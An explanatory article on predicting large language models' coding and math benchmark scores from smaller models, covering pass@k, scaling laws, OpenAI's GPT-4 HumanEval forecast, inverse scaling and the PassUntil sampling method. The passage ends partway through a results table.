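# Predicting large language models' coding and reasoning benchmark scores from smaller models

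## What is predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and usually report the percentage of problems solved. Before paying to train a large model, they train a model ladder, a series of smaller models of increasing size built the same way, and extrapolate from their results. This works very well for predicting the large model's average error in predicting ordinary text. Scores on programming and mathematics tests are much harder to extrapolate, and researchers have proposed several competing methods.

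### Why developers want the score early

Developers usually train a large model only once. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this as the reason for estimating a model's best settings before training starts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly states that tuning by trying many versions is not feasible at that scale. Developers therefore make most choices by testing the options on small models. Typical choices are the architecture, the text corpus and the training recipe, according to Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. Developers need to know which option will give the better large model, which may not be the option that gives the better small one.

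A forecast also helps developers detect problems in the training run. If the finished model falls well short of the forecast, there may be a mistake in the code, data or settings, which the developer might never notice without a forecast. OpenAI compared its predictions with the final GPT-4 run partly to gain confidence in the training.

Safety is another reason to forecast scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) want forecasts that help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes forecasting progress in software engineering as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. In the same post, OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, the leaking of test problems into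 training data. Contamination can also spoil a forecast, because leaked problems raise a model's score without improving its ability, and a forecast based on smaller models trained on clean text won't account for that increase.

### The tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), written by hand because models had already seen so much of the code on the public web. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description, and must write the rest. One of the easiest problems is to write a function that adds 1 to each number in a list. An answer counts only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. According to the tracking site CodeSOTA, the strongest models score above 95% by 2026, too close together for the test to separate them. Forecasting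 studies still use HumanEval because the small models they predict from score far lower.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the model has to find how many each person eats. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, which is 6 each. Only the final number is scored. The strongest models have done well on GSM8K for years (GPT-4 scored 92.0% in 2023), but the largest model in the ladder that van Adrichem and colleagues studied in 2026 scored 25.9%.

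In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled the Challenge part of ARC from school science exams. It has 2,590 multiple-choice questions, usually with four options. In a typical question, the model must choose which property of a mineral a person can tell just by looking: luster (the correct answer), mass, weight or hardness. Clark and colleagues kept only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that searched for matching sentences and one that counted which words occur together. A model that guesses will still score about 25% on four-option questions, whereas random guessing almost never produces a working program. This matters for forecasting because a small model that scores 26% on ARC may know almost nothing.

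### Pass rate and pass@k

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The pass rate is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Chen and colleagues give the pass rates of Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on code, on three HumanEval problems: 0.9 on the list problem above, 0.17 on one about summing certain odd numbers, and 0.005 on one about decoding a scrambled string. The average is 0.36. If a better model solved the last problem ten times as often, at 0.05, the average would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, so a model can improve greatly on hard problems with little change in its benchmark score.

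Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, a tester draws n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number s that are correct, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things out of x. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all problems.

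Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct (n = 10, s = 2). For k = 1, 8 of the 10 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. For k = 5, C(8, 5) = 56 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67 instead, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It is too low on average because the failure term, (1 − observed rate)^5, grows more when the observed rate is below the true one than it shrinks when the observed rate is equally far above.

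The score depends heavily on k, the number of samples per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The form of the answer also matters. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K when they trained it to write out its working, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. A forecaster therefore has to specify the prompt, the sampling method and k, and the tester has to use the same ones for every model in the series.

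### Training compute and loss

Developers scale up training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works backward to correct it. The largest model in Delphi, an open model ladder released in 2026, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The formula gives 6 × (25 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^9) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 10^23 on the card. It omits some of the computation needed to process long texts, but researchers accept this omission as small for ordinary settings.

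Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: zero if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half. Averaged over a large text, loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve,

L(C) = aC^b + c

with a and c positive and b negative. As C grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches c. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call c the irreducible loss. It stands for the unpredictability of the text itself: even a perfect model cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The rest is reducible loss, the part that a better model can still remove.

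Henighan and colleagues fitted this curve to images, video and mathematics problems, but they could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language, even with the largest language models of 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated it from more than 400 models, treating parameters (N) and tokens (D) separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their fitted formula as L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. The table works it out for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, and for two imaginary models, one with a tenth as many parameters and tokens and one with ten times as many.

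| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.12 | 1.81 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, which corresponds to b of about −0.15. This regularity makes extrapolation possible. The Delphi team registered a forecast of its largest model's loss in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2% of the result. But Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a scaling study's conclusions.

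### Why loss does not give the score

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with math word problems. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on web text and by accuracy on six hard benchmarks. The mean rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation. The models came from six families with different further training, so the correlation is probably stronger within one ladder of models trained the same way at different sizes. Even if loss ranks the models in a ladder correctly, the developer still needs a rule for converting a loss of 1.94 into a percentage on HumanEval.

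*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that predicting accuracy on multiple-choice tests requires predicting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The tester takes the model's probability for each option, rescales these to sum to 1, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest. For example, on a four-option question whose answer is "luster", a small model might give "luster" a probability of 0.02, "hardness" 0.01 and the other two 0.005 each. Luster then has half of the total, and the model is marked correct. If a larger model gives luster 0.04 but hardness 0.05, it is marked wrong, even though its probability for the right answer has doubled.

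The effect is large in real data. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and choosing the option with the highest probability weakened the relationship further.

Code and mathematics problems have no listed wrong options, but the model has to get every step in a chain right. Cobbe and colleagues note that a model writing one token at a time has no built-in way to correct an early mistake. Suppose a GSM8K problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 50% per step it solves the problem 0.4% of the time, at 90% per step 43% of the time, and at 99% per step 92% of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore produces a score that stays near zero for a long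 time and then climbs steeply, which is one reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The flat part of this curve is visible in the Delphi ladder, where benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Tasks also follow different curves once their scores start to change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or declines on others.

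### How to judge a forecast

The most important fact about a forecast is when it was made. A registered forecast is recorded before the result exists, as with the Delphi loss forecast and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score. In a backtest, the researcher already has the large model's score and tests whether it could have been predicted from smaller models. Most published evidence comes from backtests, which require few resources. They are also easier to get right, because the researcher can try several equations and see which comes closest to the known score. A successful backtest shows that some curve would have worked, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have chosen that curve beforehand.

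The compute gap is the predicted model's training compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one of their curves to Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP and applied it to the 10^23 FLOP model, a gap of 1,000. A prediction that is off by three points is far more impressive across a gap of 1,000 than across a gap of 5.

Errors can be reported in percentage points or as a share of the true score. In that same backtest, the new method missed the true GSM8K score of 25.9% by less than 3 percentage points, or about 12% of the score, and a standard curve missed it by 13 points, or about 50%. Neither unit is enough alone, because a three-point miss is small when the true score is 90% and very large when it is 4%. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so smaller differences mean little.

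Some studies measure relative error on a transformed score, which can mislead readers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports it on −log(pass@k). If the true pass rate is 90%, a 10% error on that scale moves the forecast by about one percentage point. If the true pass rate is 2%, the same error moves it to 1.4% or 3.0%. Relative errors in loss also look better than they are, because most of the loss is an irreducible floor that training cannot change. For a model like Chinchilla in the table above, 0.2% of the total loss is about 1.6% of the reducible part.

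Every forecast also assumes a particular way of training and prompting the model. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extended their GSM8K results in a straight line, a method they called naive, and estimated that a score of 80% would take a model with 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times larger than their largest. GPT-4 passed 80% two years later. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it used different methods from Cobbe and colleagues, mixing part of the GSM8K training set into the pretraining data and prompting the model to reason step by step.

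Finally, choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can make forecasting look easier than it is, for example if a researcher tests twenty benchmarks and presents only the five with smooth curves. Researchers can also have sensible reasons for selecting. In their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues omit every pairing of benchmark and model family in which all the models scored zero, where the forecast is trivial, or all scored above zero, where their method has less to add. They report the omitted pairings in an appendix. But applying this filter requires the large model's score, which a developer does not have before training that model.

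## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4 on HumanEval

### What the Codex models had shown

By 2021 OpenAI had evidence that HumanEval scores rise smoothly as models grow. Chen and colleagues took GPT models of eight sizes, trained each on 100 billion tokens of Python code to make the Codex series, and tested them all on the benchmark. The middle column of the table gives their scores with one sample per problem. The right-hand column is an illustrative extrapolation to the larger models, based on the assumption that −log(score) follows a power law in the number of parameters and fitted only to the 12-million and 85-million models.

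| Parameters | Actual score | Power law through the 12M and 85M models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | (fitted) |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | (fitted) |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 15% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 21% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 32% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 45% |

Chen and colleagues describe the scores as a smooth S-shaped function of the logarithm of model size. The loss on held-out Python code also changed smoothly, following a power law in which ten times more parameters cut the loss by about a quarter. But the curve in the right-hand column fits the small models well and still overshoots the largest by 16 points, so smoothness is not enough for a good forecast. Part of the reason may be that Chen and colleagues increased the number of parameters but kept the number of tokens fixed, so the larger models benefited less from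 their size than they could have.

A model's size also says little about its score unless the training data stay the same. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the problems with one sample per problem. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained on text that was 8% GitHub code, did about as well as a Codex model one-twentieth its size. Forecasting a HumanEval score therefore requires small models trained the same way as the large one.

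### The loss forecast

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to its announcement, *GPT-4*, the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run, which exposed some bugs. GPT-4 then became the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could predict accurately in advance.

The technical report contains two forecasts. The simpler one is of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI chose this text because it was large and convenient and was not in the training set, so memorization could not lower GPT-4's loss on it. The researchers fitted Henighan and colleagues' loss curve to models trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results from it. In the published plot, GPT-4's final loss is on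 the curve, at a little over 1 bit per word.

OpenAI's loss forecast spanned a 10,000-fold gap in compute, compared with 300-fold in the Delphi loss forecast. The Delphi team gave its error as a number, but OpenAI only showed the plot and wrote that the fitted law predicted the loss "with high accuracy".

### The law for pass rates

The second forecast is of performance on HumanEval, from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that this approximate relationship held across its smaller models:

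−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

C is training compute, and pass_rate(C) is the pass rate on a given problem of a model trained with that much compute. P is a set of problems, and E_P means the average over that set. The left-hand side is the mean log pass rate with its sign reversed, so it is positive and falls as the model improves. On the right, α and k are positive constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. The constant k controls how quickly performance improves with compute and is unrelated to the k in pass@k. If C is measured in units of GPT-4's own compute, as in OpenAI's plot, then C = 1 for GPT-4 and α is the forecast value of the left-hand side.

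As an invented example, suppose a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute has a value of 4.0 on the left-hand side, and a model with a thousandth has 2.0. The thousandfold increase in compute halved the value, so k is about 0.1, and another thousandfold increase should halve it again, to 1.0 for GPT-4. Raising e to minus each value gives the pass rate on a typical problem, which rises from 1.8% to 14% and then to a predicted 37%.

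Extrapolation makes measurement errors proportionally larger. If the researchers had measured 2.1 instead of 2.0 for the larger model, the forecast for GPT-4 would be 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the predicted pass rate would be 33% instead of 37%. A fit to many small models is less sensitive to a single bad measurement than this two-point fit.

Unlike the curve for loss, the law has no constant term for a floor. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100% on every problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues make the same choice for a similar law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study from Apple. They argue that a perfect model would still have some loss on text but could in principle answer every test question correctly. They add that real benchmarks contain ambiguous and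 mislabeled questions, so the true ceiling may be below 100%.

There is also a plausible reason for using the logarithm. When a model must get every step right, the probabilities of success at each step multiply, so their logarithms add. Chen and colleagues saw something close to this when they asked Codex to write programs that chain together simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. On a logarithmic scale, each operation therefore lowers the score by a roughly constant amount, so if a model gets a little better at every step, its score on that scale rises steadily even while its pass rate is still close to zero. OpenAI presents its law as a pattern in the data and does not derive it from this or any other argument.

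The pattern holds for averages over many problems. On an individual problem, OpenAI notes, performance sometimes gets worse as models grow.

### Problems that small models never solve

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a small model fails every sample on even one problem, the average over the whole set has no usable value. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of samples. It suspected that the law holds for the other problems too, but could not test this.

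The number of samples this takes depends on the pass rate. Codex's rate on the problem about decoding a scrambled string was 0.005. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, and a model with that rate has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of getting all 200 wrong. With 1,000 samples, the chance of seeing no correct answer drops below 1%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 samples per problem for each model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. PassUntil, a later method, measures such rates by sampling until a success appears.

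The restriction removes the hardest problems and the weakest models from the fit. It may also distort the remaining data. If a model's true pass rate is 0.005 on every problem in a set, and only the problems it solves at least once in 200 samples are kept, the measured rate on those problems will average about 0.008, because the filter removes problems that the model failed by chance. Small models then look better than they are, the improvement from small to large looks slower, and the forecast for the large model comes out too low. With enough samples, this effect is negligible, but OpenAI does not say how many it used.

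The filter is fair in one respect, because OpenAI could apply it before the large model existed, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues could not select their benchmarks that early.

### Why the forecast is not a HumanEval score

The usual HumanEval score is the ordinary average of the pass rates. OpenAI instead forecast the average of their logarithms, which is equivalent to forecasting the geometric mean of the pass rates. Two models with the same usual score can differ a great deal on this metric. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and a second problem 10% of the time. Its average pass rate is 0.5, but its geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3. For a model that solves both problems half the time, the average and the geometric mean are both 0.5.

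This also means that even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate doesn't determine the headline score. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a geometric mean pass rate of 0.3 on a set of 23 problems. If the model solves every problem 30% of the time, its score is 30%. If it always solves 22 of them and almost never solves the last, its score is about 96%, and the geometric mean can still be 0.3. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so the forecast gives a minimum for the score. To estimate the score more precisely, the forecaster needs to know how pass rates vary across the problems.

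OpenAI's metric also has an advantage, because it shows progress on hard problems long before the score does. On Codex's three example problems, a tenfold improvement on the hardest would barely move the ordinary average, but it would more than double the geometric mean, from 0.09 to 0.2. A forecaster wants to extrapolate such gains among the small models. But the hardest problems in a set can dominate the result. Going from 0.005 to 0.0055 on a hard problem counts as much as going from 0.9 to 0.99 on an easy one, although a user would notice only the second.

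### The six buckets

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 HumanEval problems, divided the other 149 into six difficulty buckets based on how well the smaller models did on them, and made a prediction for each bucket. Grouping problems of similar difficulty makes the metric easier to interpret, because the geometric mean of the pass rates is close to their ordinary average when the pass rates are similar.

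OpenAI says it registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began. The registration may have happened during the run, when OpenAI's staff could have seen how well the partly trained model was doing. Readers have to accept the company's word that the forecast used no such information.

The report plots the result for one bucket, the third easiest, which contains 23 coding problems, or 14% of the benchmark. The smaller models in the plot used roughly a millionth to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4 falls on the line fitted to them. OpenAI calls the predictions for this bucket very accurate and says it could measure several smaller models' pass rates well on these problems. It says the predictions for the other five buckets were almost as good, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest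 bucket.

OpenAI does not explain why the forecast went wrong on the easiest problems. One possibility is that a single unexpected failure threw it off. A large model's pass rates on easy problems should be close to 100%, so the predicted value is close to zero and one failure can exceed it. Suppose the forecast for 25 easy problems is a typical pass rate of 95%, a value of about 0.05. If GPT-4 solved one of those problems only 20% of the time, that problem alone would contribute 0.06. An unclear problem description or a faulty unit test could cause such a failure in a model of any size. The law would not account for this because it does not allow for a minimum value above zero. Another possibility is that some of the easy problems are among those on which larger models do worse.

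Even with the miss, this forecast is unusually good evidence because OpenAI made it in advance, across a 1,000-fold gap in compute, on a test that requires working programs. Most published forecasts lack at least one of these features. But the results for the six buckets are not independent, because all six predictions were based on the same small models and tested on the same large one. If GPT-4's training had gone unusually well or badly, all six would probably have missed in the same direction.

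### What an outsider can check

OpenAI did not publish its registered predictions, the plots for the other five buckets, or the list of problems in each bucket. It also did not publish the number of small models in the fit, the number of samples per problem, or the values of α and k. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or architecture, and the plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

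A reader can measure the points in the one published plot, fit a power law to them and confirm that it passes close to GPT-4. This shows that the law describes those 23 problems, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI tried other equations first, or whether it chose this bucket for the plot before or after seeing the results. OpenAI gives no figure for "almost as well", so outsiders don't know how large the errors were on the other 126 problems. Other developers can't use the fitted curve for their own models because OpenAI left out the coefficients and the true scale of the horizontal axis.

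GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full HumanEval benchmark, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no forecast of that figure, and could not have derived one from the six buckets alone, because they leave out 15 problems worth up to 9 percentage points of the score. OpenAI's own summary, that it predicted the pass rate "on a subset of the HumanEval dataset", is fair, but it would be wrong to say that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval score. The report also contains no forecast of GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K.

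Contamination adds some uncertainty. OpenAI found that about 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems, overlapped with GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 scored 65.6% without those problems, so the leak seems to have made little difference overall. It could still matter in a bucket of 23 problems, and the report does not list the number of leaked problems in each bucket. Any leak would tend to favor GPT-4 over the small models, because models trained on less text usually have fewer chances to see leaked problems.

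The Apple study is easier for outsiders to check because Krajewski and colleagues released the losses and benchmark results for all of their models. They included HumanEval among their twelve benchmarks, but they fitted a power law to the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the individual pass rates. Their evidence also comes from a backtest, and their largest model had only 6.7 times more compute than the largest in the fit, so it does not show that OpenAI's method works across a 1,000-fold gap in compute. Other outside researchers have backtested GPT-4's results on different tests, using weaker models from several companies.

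### A trend that reversed

OpenAI's report also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. This task was one of eleven winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

The task is to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. In an example from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest's results, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision, even though he won. The prompt first gives ten examples with correct answers, and in all of them good bets win and bad bets lose. A model can therefore fit the examples by checking whether the person won money, but that rule gives the wrong answer on every test question.

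The smallest models perform at chance, getting about half the questions right. Larger ones learn the misleading rule, and their accuracy falls below 50% at around 10^22 FLOP. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted even lower accuracy for still larger models. In OpenAI's plot, accuracy declines across its earlier models, but GPT-4 does well.

OpenAI's law could not have produced this forecast with any choice of α and k, because it only allows performance to improve steadily with compute. A declining curve fitted to the smaller models would also have given a wrong prediction. The task has only two possible answers, so it also has the problem with wrong options that Schaeffer and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests.

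A few months before GPT-4's release, Wei, Kim and colleagues had found similar reversals in Google's PaLM models (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). They tested all eleven prize-winning tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, the largest trained with about five times more compute than any model in the contest. Performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. They suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as checking who won the bet. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models can do the real one. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and it can't be used to predict the model size at which performance will start to recover.

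When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompts for the four tasks where scores still fell as models grew, scores on three of them recovered at the largest size and scores on the fourth became flat.

Larger models do not always recover. *Inverse Scaling* reports that GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a famous saying, and did worse than every GPT-3 model. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse. This is the opposite of the pattern in Hindsight Neglect. A forecaster who sees only the first part of such a curve is unlikely to predict the rest.

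OpenAI's example is somewhat ambiguous because its plot is not a proper model ladder. It shows three models from the company's public service, ada, babbage and curie, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prize organizers were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, and whether the plotted version had already been post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reversal could come from scale, a change in training, or both. The PaLM results make scale a plausible cause, because three of the four PaLM sizes came from one published series and the fourth followed the same training procedure.

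*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models on the task (Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini), and most of them were close to perfect regardless of how long they reasoned.

### OpenAI's later practice

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". This plan was more ambitious than its work on GPT-4, which covered one benchmark and for which it may have registered the predictions during the training run. The report's credits name Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky as the leads for capability prediction. OpenAI was more cautious in the launch announcement, where it wrote that it was only "starting to develop methodology" for measures other than loss and was increasing its efforts to give society better guidance about future systems.

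It is unclear whether OpenAI followed this plan. The company could have registered forecasts privately, as it did for GPT-4, when it published its predictions only with the results. Its later statements about forecasting concern risks more than benchmark scores. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which made a dedicated team responsible for "research, evaluations, monitoring, and forecasting of risks". In the framework, OpenAI also promised to invest in "rigorous capability evaluations and forecasting", as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

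OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* ties the company's decisions to two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development. A forecast would be especially useful for the Critical threshold, since the company would want the safeguards ready before training produces such a model. OpenAI can apply these rules, though, by testing models during training to see whether they have crossed a threshold.

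Some of OpenAI's public warnings are forecasts of this broader kind. In December 2025 the company said that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It pointed to rapid recent progress, including GPT-5's score of 27% that August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden pieces of text. The warning predicted a risk category, which would be hard to score the way one can score a predicted pass rate.

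OpenAI has also changed how it improves its models since GPT-4. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". A curve fitted only to training compute, like the one for GPT-4, cannot account for gains from changing the post-training or letting a model reason for longer.

OpenAI still uses smaller runs to prepare for larger ones. In 2026, it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It said it wanted to assess how the models behave, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend.

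## Measuring small models that almost always fail

OpenAI fitted its law only to problems that every small model had solved at least once. On a harder benchmark, where the small models fail every problem, that rule leaves no data. If two models trained with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP both score zero, a curve that reaches 1% at 10^23 FLOP fits almost perfectly, and so does one that reaches 99%. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Both models scored near zero, and the curve predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 12%.

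A model that scores zero on a benchmark usually still has some chance of solving its problems. If a model has a 0.1% chance on each HumanEval problem and gets one try at each, it will score zero 85% of the time. A model with a 1% chance will still score zero 19% of the time, so an ordinary test often can't tell the two apart. Researchers have tried to measure such differences by sampling far more answers and by making the problems easier.

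### Sampling until a success

A tester who draws a fixed number of samples has to guess beforehand how many a hard problem will need. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoid the guess with a method they call PassUntil. The tester checks each answer as soon as the model produces it and stops once r answers have been correct. If this took K samples, the estimate is

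pass rate ≈ r / K

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also capped K at 10,000 samples for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other tests, so that sampling would eventually stop on problems the model could not solve.

The number of samples needed to measure a pass rate is inversely proportional to that rate. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the first success takes 100,000 samples on average, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100,000. One success also gives only a rough estimate. To measure the rate to within about 10%, the tester needs around 100 successes, or 10 million samples for a single problem.

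Rough estimates of very low pass rates are still useful because the forecast uses the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester measures 2 in 100,000, −log(pass rate) falls from 11.5 to 10.8, a change of 6%. The same twofold error at a pass rate of 10% would change it by 30%.

A more serious problem is that r/K can be biased. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed number of samples most probable. But with r = 1 it is much too high on average, because a lucky success on the first sample counts as a pass rate of 100%. The relative error is largest for the weakest models. For a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, and for a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about eleven times too high. With r = 2, the average estimate is about twice the true rate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead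 removes the bias but requires at least two successes. The bias may not affect the HumanEval results much, because the pass rates that Hu and colleagues list for two of its problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they drew a fixed number of samples there.

### The forecast for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two model ladders, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained one ladder on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and general text. In each ladder, they fitted a curve to the six smaller models' results and used it to predict the largest model's.

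Their formula is close to OpenAI's, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

pass rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

They derive it from the scaling law for loss. The negative logarithm of the probability that a model writes a particular answer is the sum of its losses on the answer's tokens. If each loss shrinks toward zero as the same power of N, their sum does too. The argument assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than all others and that the model improves at the same speed on every token. Neither assumption is quite true of programs, which a model can write correctly in many ways.

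In the simplest version, Hu and colleagues averaged the pass rates over the whole test and fitted one curve to the averages. A problem that a small model never solves adds zero to the average, so they did not have to discard it as OpenAI did. But easy problems dominate the average. Across the six smaller models, the pass rate on one easy HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on a hard one it rose from zero to 0.8%. Growth on the easy problem has to slow down soon, just as growth on the hard one becomes noticeable, so a single curve may not describe both.

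In the second version, they therefore fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the predictions. Some problems were so hard that the small models had too few successes to fit. For these, Hu and colleagues used the model's loss on a reference solution, the correct answer supplied with the benchmark. They measured how loss relates to pass rate on the easier problems, predicted the large model's loss on each hard problem, and converted it. For HumanEval on the code-only ladder, the relationship was

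−log(pass rate) = 0.22 × (total loss on the reference solution)

If the reference were the only correct program, the factor would be 1. A model with a total loss of 20 on the reference has about a two in a billion chance of writing it exactly, but with a factor of 0.22, it has a 1.2% chance of writing some program that works. The factor was 0.96 on a test about dates, where answers are short and can't vary much.

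The table compares both versions with the largest model's actual results. The percentages in brackets are errors relative to the actual pass rate.

| Test | Training data | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
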